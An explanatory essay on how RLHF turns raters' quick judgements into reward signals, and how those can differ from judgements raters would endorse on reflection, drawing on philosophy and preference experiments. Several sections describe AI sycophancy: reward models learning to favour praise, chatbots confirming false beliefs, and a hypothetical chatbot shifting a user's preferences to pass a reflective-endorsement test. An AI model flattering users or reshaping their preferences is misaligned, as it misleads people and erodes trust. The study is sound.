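# Momentary and considered preferences: when raters' first judgements differ from what they would endorse on reflection

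## How a rater's judgement becomes a training signal

Developers train AI chatbots partly on the opinions of *raters*, who judge which answer is better. Raters may be paid annotators or ordinary users. A rater's *momentary judgement* is the preference they give at once, usually within seconds or a few minutes of reading. Their *considered judgement* is the preference they give after a stated procedure of thinking, checking or discussion. When the two differ, a chatbot trained on momentary judgements may learn a preference that its raters would withdraw on reflection.

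Developers rely on opinion because much of what people ask a chatbot has no single correct answer to check against. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict text, which makes it fluent but does not settle which of many fluent answers is good. A program can check a sum, but it cannot check a poem in the same way. *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of Lambert's book on these methods, illustrates this with two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish. A reader can usually pick the better poem, even though nobody can write down a formula for it.

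Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such picks to train a system. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, well before chatbots used it. Contractors watched pairs of clips of the system's behaviour, each lasting one to two seconds, and chose the clip closer to the goal. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and the system then learned to behave in ways the network scored highly. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, a movement the researchers could not easily have written a scoring rule for.

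### From a choice to a score

For chatbots, raters make pairwise comparisons of texts instead of clips. They see one prompt and two responses and say which response is better, and many forms also ask by how much. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale with no middle, which forces the rater to take a side. Developers commonly reduce the graded answer to "A" or "B" before training. Some forms ask raters to assess each response before comparing them. *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a language model for businesses, describes raters who score each response from 1 to 5, may mark common faults, and then choose between the two. These ratings were used to test models against each other, not to train them.

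Users give feedback in a simpler form, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single response, which provides one bit of information and no comparison with an alternative. A pairwise label records only which of two responses the rater preferred, and both may be wrong or both excellent.

The *reward model* is the network that learns from these labels. It takes in a prompt and a response and puts out one number, the reward, written r. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture, lists what that single number has to cover: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the rater's culture and the design of the form. To fit the scores to the labels, developers usually use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

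P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 2.5 and response B a score of 1.5. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that a rater will choose A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the prediction. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work in much the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

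Training uses the formula to fit the scores to the raters' choices. For each label, the developers' software computes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. In the case above, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. The software then adjusts the network to reduce the total penalty. If 73% of raters choose A over B, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is about 1. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) states the aim that the scores should reproduce the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers A.

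In the last stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers keep the language model close to its starting point during this stage so that training for a higher score does not change it too much. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the same labelled pairs.

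### Time per comparison, and what else goes into training

The 2017 contractors took three to five seconds to compare a typical pair of clips. Comparing text takes longer, and how much longer depends on the text. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) used deliberately hard questions with long answers, and a plain A-or-B choice between them took 419 seconds, or about seven minutes.

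Raters also differ in how long they take. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people compared pairs of stories of roughly 500 words each and rated them on six dimensions. The median time per pair was 108 seconds for the fastest rater and 418 for the slowest. To read every word in 108 seconds, a rater would have to read more than 500 words a minute, even if they spent no time on the ratings.

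These research studies suggest that comparing two long texts takes roughly two to seven minutes, a good part of it spent reading. Short answers presumably take less time, and a company's own raters may work faster or slower. Raters therefore have little time to rebuild a spreadsheet or look up a source.

Lambert writes in *Preference Data* that the exact balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is not publicly known. Training has been shifting towards AI labels, largely because they are cheaper. Lambert estimates in *Synthetic Data & Distillation* that, as of 2026, a single human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, while a label from an AI model costs less than a cent.

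AI labels are often based on written principles. In Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, a language model reads two responses and picks the one that better fits a principle from a written list. These choices are then used in training just as a rater's would be. In a newer method, an AI model checks each answer against a rubric, which is a list of criteria for one particular prompt. Lambert reports that leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that the better methods in the research literature for combining human and AI labels send the hard cases to people and the rest to AI.

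Lambert also offers a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but carry little bias, while AI labels are consistent but biased. That may well hold as a comparison, but human labels can still have bias worth worrying about. He warns of raters who reward length or *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or usefulness.

### One business plan, three kinds of variation

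A hypothetical case shows how such a bias can arise. A founder asks a chatbot to review a business plan. The company has $200,000 in the bank and will spend $30,000 more each month than it earns. Response A praises the plan, tightens its prose and proposes a stronger opening. Response B points out from the cash table that six months of losses will use up $180,000, leaving $20,000, which will not cover the seventh month.

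A rater reads both and picks A, which is pleasant to read and looks finished. The rater then works through the figures and finds that B has them right. The rater also remembers that a review is meant to find faults while there is still time to fix them, and now prefers B. The rater cared about the founder's company all along, so this change didn't require a new standard from outside. On the first reading, the rater had not seen what that concern implied.

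The training data contain only the rater's first pick, stored as a prompt, two responses, and a mark showing that they chose A. A different sequence of events could have produced the same record.

A rater's label can contain random error. The rater may have misclicked, lost track, or found the responses so close that something trivial decided the choice. Random error has no consistent direction, so the same rater might choose differently on another day for no reason. Some of it is always present. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a study in which ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days, with their earlier answers hidden. They chose the same side in 51 of them, or 68%. The figure was 74% where they had first called one response "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, some of the mismatches may be changes to a tie rather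 than to the other response, and three days is long enough for people to really change their minds. Even so, a single label is clearly an unreliable record of what one person prefers.

The mark may also reflect a disagreement between raters. A second rater could check every figure and still prefer A, because they think the founder already knows about the shortfall and needs clean prose for tomorrow's investor meeting. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, note that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. These raters might still disagree after thinking longer. In the study by CH-Wang and colleagues, four raters judged the same 100 items and reached an agreement score of 0.47, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Some of the disagreement is error,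 but some probably comes from lasting differences between raters. He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, a study of 32 trained raters, found that raters who often answered "neutral" when judging helpfulness also tended to do so when judging harmlessness, with a correlation of 0.73, which pure noise would not produce.

The business-plan rater's change of mind happens within one person, so it is not a disagreement between raters. Nor is it random error, because most raters who checked the figures would switch in the same direction, from A to B. Before checking, the same raters lean towards A, perhaps because of *surface cues*, features such as length, fluency or a confident tone that are quick to notice but may not reflect quality.

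The Bradley-Terry formula does not separate these histories, because it treats every choice of the lower-scoring response as noise around one gap in reward. Christiano and colleagues allowed separately for error by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 95%. This allowance is the same in both directions, so it cannot correct for raters who share a bias in one direction.

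### What averaging removes

The usual remedy for noisy labels is to collect more of them. Whether that works depends on which kind of variation is present, and a little algebra shows why. Write the gap in reward between A and B, as it appears to rater i at first reading, as

gap for rater i = g + s + u_i + e_i

Here g is the gap the average rater would settle on after checking, and s is the average shift from judging immediately. For each rater i, u_i is that rater's own departure from the average, and e_i is random error. Across many raters, u_i and e_i average out to zero, so the mean gap approaches g + s, and collecting more labels does not change s.

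For the business plan, let g be −1, so that considered judgements favour B, and for simplicity let the raters be alike, so that u_i is zero. With no shift, the Bradley-Terry formula gives A 27% of quick labels, all through random error. If the first impression adds two points in A's favour, the gap becomes +1 and A gets 73% of quick labels. The table gives the chance that a majority of quick labels picks A, the response these raters would reject on checking.

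| Quick labels on the pair | Random error only | Random error and a shared shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 73% |
| 3 | 18% | 82% |
| 11 | 5% | 95% |
| 101 | under 0.01% | over 99.99% |

Eleven labels are already fairly reliable if raters' errors are only random, but if a shared error shifts their judgements in the same direction, each added label makes the wrong result more certain. The data also look better as labels are added, because the standard error on A's share falls from about 4.4 percentage points with 100 labels to under half a point with 10,000. The developers then get a very precise estimate of the momentary preference.

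Averaging settles disagreement between raters, without removing it, by giving the reward model a compromise between people who may each be right by their own standards. Whether that compromise is fair depends on whose preferences should count, a question that would remain even if every rater had checked the figures.

Developers seldom collect 101 labels for one pair, but one quick label on each of 10,000 business plans has much the same effect if the raters lean towards praise each time. This is because a reward model combines what it learns from similar prompts. Developers then train the language model to increase a score that favours praise.

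Quick labels can still be useful. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, aggregation can be expected to work when raters understand the question in the same way, hold stable views, and use a form that captures those views without distortion. They accept that many comparisons with a clear difference in quality plausibly meet these conditions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, gives an example from a public dataset in which a user asks for the name of the South African president. One response names Jacob Zuma, the other Cyril Ramaphosa, and the user prefers the second. Someone who knows the answer can make this choice without further reflection. The business plan is harder to judge because the decisive fact is in a table, and a rater can give an answer without reading it. To measure how much judgements shift in that case, researchers have to ask the same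 raters again after giving them time and the cash table.

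## What it means to endorse a judgement on reflection

*Reflective endorsement* means approving of a judgement, after deliberation, according to one's own values. Suppose researchers go back to the business-plan rater with the cash table and twenty more minutes, and the rater switches from A to B. The second answer is a better guide for a chatbot only if it comes closer to what the rater cares about. It may not, because by then the rater may be tired or may have talked to someone persuasive. Philosophers have argued since at least the 1970s over what makes a value someone's own and how much deliberation is enough, and AI researchers have borrowed many of their answers.

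### Which desires a person stands behind

Harry Frankfurt, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), described people who want things they would rather not want. An unwilling drug addict craves a drug but also wants not to act on that craving. The craving is a first-order desire, and the wish about it is a second-order one. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*, a set of teaching notes, repeats his example of a psychologist who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving to understand them, but doesn't intend to take the drug. She has a second-order desire but lacks what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition, the wish that a particular desire should lead to action. The addict has such a volition but acts on the craving anyway. According to notes from Pomona College, Frankfurt held that having a free will means being free to will what one wants to will.

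A rater can be in a mild version of the addict's position. They may notice that response A's warmth attracted them, but not want warmth to decide which review they pick. In that case, on Frankfurt's account, they do not endorse the choice.

This does not fully cover the business-plan case. The rater who first picked A may have had the right second-order wish, to be moved by the quality of the review, and believed that they were, but they had missed a number in a table. Gary Watson raised a different problem in *Free Agency* (1975): a second-order wish is itself a desire, so why should it take priority over the others? A rater might distrust warmth only because a stern teacher taught them to, and might drop the distrust after thinking about where it came from.

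### Considered judgements and reflective equilibrium

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls describes "considered judgments" as those people make when their moral capacities are least likely to be distorted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, this requires the ability, the opportunity and the desire to decide correctly, and Rawls would discard judgements made with hesitation or little confidence. Edward, in a paper on Rawls's method, adds being upset to the states that Rawls distrusts.

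A rater who reads two long texts in under two minutes may have the ability and the desire to judge them well, but hardly the opportunity. Rawls's confidence test would help less here, because it only removes judgements the rater is unsure of, and a rater who prefers the more polished text may feel quite sure.

Rawls uses "considered judgements" for the judgements that reflection starts from, whereas research on raters uses the term for the judgements that reflection produces. Rawls calls the end of this process reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the method as working back and forth between judgements about particular cases and the principles that govern them. Edward explains that a person may revise a theory to fit their judgements, or revise the judgements to fit the theory, until the theory entails the judgements that remain.

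The business-plan rater might start with the principle that a good review points out whatever would make the company fail, which favours B. The rater then thinks of a teenager's school project, where this seems needlessly harsh, and limits the principle to plans whose author is about to risk real money. The narrower principle still favours B for the founder, and the rater now has a reason for treating the two cases differently.

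Critics object that the method does not determine which principles to keep. A rater could narrow the principle to exclude the school project, or keep it and decide that the teenager deserves the blunt review too. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, a defence of the approach, argues that this objection only works if such matters can be settled independently of anyone's judgement, and that they cannot. That is a fair answer to critics who have no better method, but it is less useful to a developer who has to store one label, because the same rater could reach either conclusion without making a mistake.

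### The procedure is part of the definition

AI researchers have proposed designing machines to act on the judgements people would reach on reflection. In a 2014 essay of the same name, Paul Christiano described "approval-directed agents", which take whichever action their overseer would rate highest after considering it at length, rather than pursuing goals of their own. In *Predicting Slow Judgment*, a talk on a related project, Evans uses five days as an example of how long this consideration might take.

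Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that the success of such schemes depends on facts about people, including how they reason and when help improves their answers. They proposed studying those facts by experiment before the AI systems exist. In one design, two people play the AI debaters while another person judges who is right.

Evans writes h(x; t) for a person's judgement about an item x after time t, and h*(x) for the same person's judgement after long deliberation and research. In his example, Alice estimates the chance that a politician's claim about cutting his state's government is true. She gives 50% after 20 seconds, 40% after 60, 20% after 320, 25% after 540, and 0% at the end. Her estimate rises between 320 and 540 seconds, so deliberating a little longer need not bring her closer to her final view. Evans aims at Alice's slow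 judgement rather than the truth of the claim, partly because he is ultimately interested in questions of preference, where there is no fact to look up.

Time alone does not describe a procedure, however. Evans lists several things that can make a judgement slow, among them long chains of reasoning, running experiments and discussion with experts. Five days of one may lead somewhere different from five days of another. A fuller notation is

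J(i, x, d)

where i is the person, x is the question, and d is the *deliberation procedure*, meaning the time, information, tools and help that the person gets. The momentary judgement is J(i, x, d₀), with d₀ standing for a few minutes and the two texts. A considered judgement is J(i, x, d) for some other d that the researchers have written down. The phrase "what this rater would prefer on reflection" has no definite value until somebody fills in d, much as "the temperature in Paris" has none until somebody names a time. The wording of x matters as well, because "Which review is better?" and "Which review would help this founder more?" are different questions.

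Two reasonable procedures can lead the business-plan rater to different preferences. Under d₁, the rater spends twenty minutes alone with the cash table and a calculator, finds the shortfall, and prefers B. Under d₂, the rater spends twenty minutes on the phone with the founder, who already knows about the shortfall, has a lender lined up, and only wants better prose. The rater then prefers A. So J(i, x, d₁) = B and J(i, x, d₂) = A, for the same person with the same values and the same two texts.

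The rater should arguably have had both the spreadsheet and the phone call, since the call supplied a fact that the spreadsheet lacked. With both, the rater favours A. But a call to the lender might then reveal that nobody has approved the loan, and the rater would go back to B. Each extra step is an improvement by ordinary standards, and none is obviously the last. Someone has to decide where to stop, and the rater's concern for the founder does not settle that.

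### Advice from a fully informed self

Some philosophers avoid the stopping problem by requiring reflection to be complete. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings to mind the relevant available facts. By this test, the rater's liking for response A would have to survive vividly imagining the month when the founder cannot pay the staff.

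Peter Railton developed a different version in *Moral Realism* (1986). His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and wants milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids instead. The business plan shows why Railton asks what the informed person would want for his actual self, rather than what he would choose for himself. A founder who knew everything would have no use for response B, because they would already know what it warns about, but they would still want their actual, less informed self to receive it.

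David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubted that anyone could be informed in the way such accounts require. To compare two lives, the adviser has to know what each is like to live. Some experiences rule others out, since a person who has sampled a hundred ways of living can no longer know what it is like to have known only one. Having the adviser forget each life before living the next doesn't obviously help, because the adviser still has to compare them. Connie Rosati objected in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that absorbing so much information might change a person's character. The person could then reasonably ask why advice from someone with a different character should bind them.

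Defenders can reply by requiring only that the rater have the relevant information. The objections have little force for narrow questions, such as which of two reviews of a business plan is better, because a rater can compare the reviews without living two lives, and reading a cash table does not turn the rater into a different person. The objections matter more when a user asks a chatbot whether to leave a marriage or give up a religion, because knowing the options well could change the person who is choosing. Requiring only relevant information also brings back a smaller version of the stopping problem, since someone has to decide what is relevant.

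Economists face a related problem when they try to work out what people would choose if they made no errors. *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden, 2016) criticises this project for assuming that each person has an inner rational agent with stable preferences, which a faulty psychological shell distorts. If a diner takes cake when it is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is at the front, an economist may want to remove the effect of position and recover the true preference, but the diner may not have one.

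*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research in which people's preferences varied with whether they had to choose, rate or price the same options. This suggests that people can form a preference while answering. A rater who has to pick between two equally good poems about goldfish may produce a *non-attitude*, an answer given on the spot by someone who holds no stable view on the question. Removing the influence of layout or length from that answer might not reveal any underlying preference.

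J(i, x, d) refers only to the answer that a real person gives after a real procedure, so we don't have to assume an inner rational agent to use it. This makes the claim safer but more limited. Researchers who report that raters preferred B after twenty minutes with the cash table have described what those raters did, but they still need a separate argument for trusting that procedure over another. That argument is easy to make for the business plan, because the procedure uncovers a mistake about money that the raters themselves would want to avoid, but it is much harder to make for the poems.

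### When reflecting changes the person

Even when the information is fixed, the order in which a rater receives it may affect the judgement. A rater might talk to an investor who thinks blunt criticism is a form of respect, and to a writing teacher who has watched early criticism make people give up. The teacher may sound soft after the investor, and the investor may sound careless after the teacher, so the rater could end with B in one order and A in the other after hearing the same arguments for the same length of time. Researchers can detect this path dependence by varying the order between raters. If the answers split by order, the sensible conclusion is that reflection leaves the question open, and calling either answer the considered one would hide that.

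Reflection may also change what the rater cares about. After some months among investors, a rater who used to judge reviews by how they helped the founder might judge them by how they affect returns, a standard the rater would not have approved of before. If the investors lied or made threats, we have good reason to discount the change. If they did neither, it is harder to tell whether the rater learned something or adopted the investors' priorities without good reason.

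One possible test, though too strict, is whether the same persuasion would have worked for the opposite conclusion. A speaker who could have talked the rater into anything was probably not relying on good reasons. But professional training would often fail this test too, because people tend to absorb the standards of whichever profession trains them, and few regard those standards as brainwashing.

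Another approach is to ask the person which kinds of influence they accept. Their answer is also a judgement that they could give at once or after some procedure, so d has to be chosen again for that judgement. This regress has no natural end, but in practice people can stop it by making a decision. Researchers can describe a procedure to raters beforehand and ask whether they would accept its result. If a rater agrees, that gives the result some authority, though it doesn't prove that the procedure finds the rater's true values.

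Kanwal and Tran's own definition shows what happens if the later self simply gets the last word. They describe a person's preferences at time t as a state, θ_t, which changes as the person interacts with an AI system. A trajectory τ is the whole history of the interaction, including the world, the person's preferences and beliefs, and what the system did. The person endorses that history on reflection if

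D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here D_refl measures how dissatisfied the person is when they look back with θ_T, their preferences at the final time T, and ε is how much dissatisfaction the designers will tolerate. Dissatisfaction is high when the person would prefer some readily available alternative to what happened. This accounts for people who resent a hard training programme at the time but are glad of it afterwards.

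But the system can affect θ_T, the user's preferences at time T. Suppose a founder consults a chatbot for six months. If the chatbot reviews every plan bluntly, the founder still values accuracy most at the end but regrets some discouraging weeks, and has a dissatisfaction of 2 on a ten-point scale. If it praises every plan instead, the founder gradually comes to value encouragement over accuracy and, judging by those new preferences, has a dissatisfaction of only 1. With a limit of ε = 1.5, the flattering version passes and the blunt one fails. A system could therefore satisfy the condition by changing the preferences used to judge it. The definition also doesn't require the founder to deliberate at time T, so an opinion could count as reflective endorsement just because it came later.

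Kanwal and Tran anticipate the problem of influence and add further conditions, one of which limits the total difference over time between the person's expected preferences under the system and under a baseline. Suppose the founder gives accuracy a weight of 0.8 and would have kept it there, but the flattering chatbot lowers it by 0.1 each month. Over six months, the monthly gaps grow from 0.1 to 0.6 and add up to 2.1, so a limit of 1 would rule this version out. The blunt version passes because it doesn't change the weight, but it still exceeds the limit on dissatisfaction. The designers would have to relax a limit or find a kinder way for the chatbot to be accurate.

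They also cap the gap at each time step, which they say is meant to limit how fast preferences shift. As written, the cap applies to the distance from the baseline, not to the change since the previous step, so it would allow a sudden jump to just under the cap. A separate condition forbids the system from increasing, on average, the factual errors that influence a person's preferences. This would rule out a chatbot that led the founder to believe the company was safe, but not one whose user knows the figures and has come to prefer praise.

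Much depends on the choice of baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in others, such as education, where changing people is part of the purpose. They concede that a baseline of no intervention suits addiction badly, because the person's existing path may be harmful. They also consider a stricter rule from Carroll and colleagues, which would accept only policies that are at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences the person might have, but they object that it would often recommend doing nothing. They conclude that once a model allows preferences to change, the right target is underdetermined until someone decides which changes count as improvements.

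### Criteria that developers have published

In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic accepts the kinds of reliance on Claude that a person would endorse on reflection. Its example is someone who asks for code and does not want a lesson in how to write it. The example is persuasive for a person who needs a working script this afternoon. The same person might feel differently after failing a programming interview, and the phrase "on reflection" does not specify which judgement should count.

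OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, has a more direct rule. Under the February 2025 version, the assistant should act as a firm sounding board when users want critical feedback on their work, and should not hand out praise. A reviewer who follows that rule would write something closer to response B, without having to predict what the founder would think later. But OpenAI has then made the judgement on the founder's behalf, and a founder who already knows about the shortfall may have to explain that before getting the help they want.

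### Testing choices against rules that people have endorsed

One practical way to check people's choices against their own standards comes from an experiment in economics. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked 110 people, mostly Ohio State University undergraduates, which rules they wanted their choices between lotteries to follow. They then gave participants choices in which people often break those rules, and showed them where their choices conflicted with the rules they had selected.

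The participants began with the rules, which the researchers presented as diagrams with coloured circles in place of lotteries. Under one rule, transitivity, a person who picks A over B and B over C should pick A over C. For each rule, participants could either let it determine a choice for them or make that choice themselves, and their payment could depend on the decision. The researchers also offered the opposite of each rule, to find out whether people would agree to anything that looked official. Under the opposite of transitivity, the same person should pick C over A. Participants accepted the six ordinary rules about 85% of the time and the opposites only about 10% of the time.

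They then made 33 choices between lotteries. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's example of a conflict, someone picks a 20% chance of $10 over both a 40% chance of $6 and a 20% chance of $7, but switches to the 40% chance of $6 when the $7 lottery is removed. This breaks the rule that removing an option the person didn't choose should not change their choice. Endorsing a rule did little to help people follow it. The violation rate was 30% among people who had accepted a rule and 24% among those who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

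Finally, the participants saw each rule they had accepted beside the choices that broke it. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or do neither. In 47% of the 468 violations, they changed the choices to fit the rule. They dropped the rule in 13% and left the conflict unresolved in 37%. The results varied widely between rules.

| Rule | Accepted the rule | Violations | Changed choices | Dropped rule | Left conflict |
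|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing an unchosen option changes nothing | 83% | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| A over B and B over C means A over C | 83% | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| The same pair always gets the same choice | 85% | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Replacing a part that both lotteries share changes nothing | 82% | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Mixing both lotteries with the same third one changes nothing | 83% | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
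| Better odds of a high prize, at every prize level, always win | 90% | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |

The overall figure of 47% depends heavily on which questions the researchers asked. The last rule in the table accounted for 194 of the 468 violations, and without it the share of changed choices rises to about 59%. That rule was also the most popular at the start. People may endorse a principle almost unanimously and still not notice, or not care, that their own choice breaks it.

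Nielsen and Rehbeck treat a choice that someone revises to fit an endorsed rule as a mistake by that person's own standards. The opposite rules, which were designed to be unattractive, provide a check on this interpretation. When participants resolved a conflict with a rule, they sided with the rule about 79% of the time if it was an ordinary rule and 36% of the time if it was an opposite one. Much of this deference therefore seems to come from the content of the rules, although 36% is high for rules designed to be unattractive.

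The check failed in a follow-up with 500 people online, which covered only the rule about mixing in a third lottery. Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of violations, the same rate as for its opposite. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data and ran a new preregistered experiment with 451 people on the rule about unchosen options. They confirmed that people want to follow the standard rules, but found that people see only violations of that rule and of transitivity as mistakes. They suggest that the other rules may be too complex for people to recognise a violation even when someone points it out.

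Leaving a conflict unresolved is hard to interpret for the same reason. The participant may reject the rule in this one case, may not have understood it, or may be tired. In a version of the experiment where keeping a choice for oneself cost a dollar, people left 33% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity and 65% at their last, which suggests that fatigue contributes.

In the online study, participants with below-average scores on a test of cognitive reflection changed their choices in 36% of conflicts and dropped the rule in 17%. Those with above-average scores did each about equally often (27% and 30%). This also complicates the idea that more reflective people correct themselves more. Reflection may lead a person to doubt the principle as much as the choice, as Rawls's method allows. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that this procedure, like a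 rival one that confronts people with their violations directly, involves some "education" or "preaching". The explanation on the screen is part of d, and different wording might produce different revisions.

Researchers could adapt the design to raters. Before seeing any responses, a rater would say whether a review should put a fatal cash shortfall ahead of good prose, and would separately consider the opposite rule. After picking A, the rater would see the rule beside the cash table and could change the pick, drop the rule or leave both alone. A second group would compare the two responses again without any reminder, to show how many picks change anyway. The rules would be hard to write because what people want from a review is much harder to state precisely than transitivity, and a rater may only discover the exception about tomorrow's investor meeting when they see the case.

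## Why a first judgement can differ from a considered one

The rater who picked the flattering review of the business plan may never have looked at the cash table. Or they may have seen the shortfall but enjoyed the praise and forgotten what a review is for. Or they may have been tired at the end of a long shift and picked whichever review looked finished.

Each of these raters needs a different remedy. Checking the figures would give the one who skipped the table the missing information. The one who lost sight of the purpose already has the figures but has misapplied their own values, so a reminder of what they set out to judge would help more. The tired one's state is temporary, so the simplest remedy is to ask again the next morning.

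Researchers have studied several specific reasons why a first judgement can differ from a considered one. In most of their experiments, they compare different responses or different groups of people, and do not ask anyone to judge again after reflecting. These experiments can show what sways a quick judgement, but only suggest what the considered one would be. Some reversals have no cause worth looking for, because the rater had no real opinion when first asked (a "non-attitude").

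### Surface cues in place of quality

A rater can see within seconds which of two answers is longer or has more headings, but needs more time to find out which is correct. In psychology's lens model of judgement, people use cues they can observe to infer a quality they cannot. Length is often a fair cue, since a thorough answer usually needs more words than a careless one. It misleads when the extra words are padding, which a rater in a hurry may not notice.

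Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, measured how strongly such cues are associated with ratings. They used PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which up to four chatbots answered the same opening message and a participant rated each answer from 1 to 100. They analysed 29,347 answers rated by 1,396 people, adjusting for which chatbot wrote each answer and where it appeared on the screen. The table shows how the rating changed with each one-standard-deviation increase in a feature, which is a typical amount of variation among answers to the same message.

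| Feature of the answer | Change in rating (points) |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Similarity in meaning to the user's message | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence (few cut-off or repeated passages) | +1.58 |
| Words of caution | +0.05 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | −2.14 |

Before their conversations, participants had rated how important it was for an answer to be factual, safe, creative and so on. Nobody had asked them about length, yet length had the strongest association with their ratings of the answers.

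Part of this preference for longer answers is probably sensible. The median answer had only 57 words, so a longer one may often have covered more of the question. Length also mattered more when the participant had written a long message, which makes sense if long questions need long answers. On reflection, participants would keep the sensible part of the preference and drop the rest, but the ratings don't show how large each part is.

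After each conversation, participants rated the answer they had liked best on qualities such as being "factual and informative". They rated longer answers as more factual, but their ratings had almost no relation to how many numbers and names an answer contained per hundred words, a rough measure of concrete information. This suggests that raters used length as a sign of factual content. It doesn't prove that length misled them, because a longer answer with the same density of numbers and names contains more of them in total.

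Confidence and fluency may work in a similar way. Chen and colleagues cite Hosking and colleagues (2024), who found that people judge assertive responses to be more factual than they are. They also cite work on processing fluency, or how easily people take in a text, which can improve a reader's impression regardless of the content. This would favour Response A, whose prose has been tightened. To correct for it, the rater would have to set the prose aside and list what each review claims about the company.

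### Claims that nobody checks

After the rater has listed the claims, someone has to check whether they are true. A rater who thinks about a quotation for twenty minutes without looking for its source still won't know whether the source exists, so the deliberation procedure has to give raters access to a search engine, a calculator or an expert.

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down that users give chatbots show what happens when users do not check the answers. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used a language model to classify more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated. It flagged those in which Claude might have distorted the user's picture of reality, for example by confirming a delusion or giving a precise answer to something nobody could know. Flagged conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up than rated conversations as a whole.

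The share was still above average where the transcript showed that the user had come to believe something false, but well below average where users had acted against their own values, often with signs of regret. In a separate sample, most users who had adopted a false belief kept expressing it. People seem to have rated a conversation lower when they found out that something had gone wrong, and many never found out.

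The low ratings for regretted actions are less informative than they look. The classifier often identified these actions from users' statements, such as "I regretted it instantly", and someone who has just written that is unlikely to press thumbs-up. The high ratings from people who held false beliefs do not have this problem. But users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated more accurate ones.

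In about one in 2,100 (0.048%) of 1.5 million ordinary conversations from one week in December 2025, the classifier found signs that the user had adopted a false belief. The researchers consider this a lower bound because a single transcript seldom shows what a user went on to believe.

These distortions most often concerned what other people were thinking or feeling. A user may ask what an ex-partner's silence means and get a confident explanation that no search could confirm. The user would then benefit from realizing that the chatbot could not have known the answer either.

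### Agreement and flattery

Agreement is pleasant and easy to mistake for good judgement. A person who reads that they handled a quarrel well is more likely to notice the support than to notice that the answer hardly mentions the other person.

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues documented sycophancy in several commercial assistants. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) summarises that work as showing that people's choices in existing preference data favoured responses that matched the user's views. The preference was therefore in the labels before any model was trained on them.

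Later experiments varied the flattery deliberately. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 804 people read about quarrels from the discussion site Reddit, where other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They imagined themselves as the writer and read an AI reply that either took their side or told them they were at fault. In another, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that had been instructed to either justify or condemn their behaviour.

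The table gives the difference between people who got the flattering AI and people who got the critical one.

| Measure | Imagined quarrel | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +6% | +9% |
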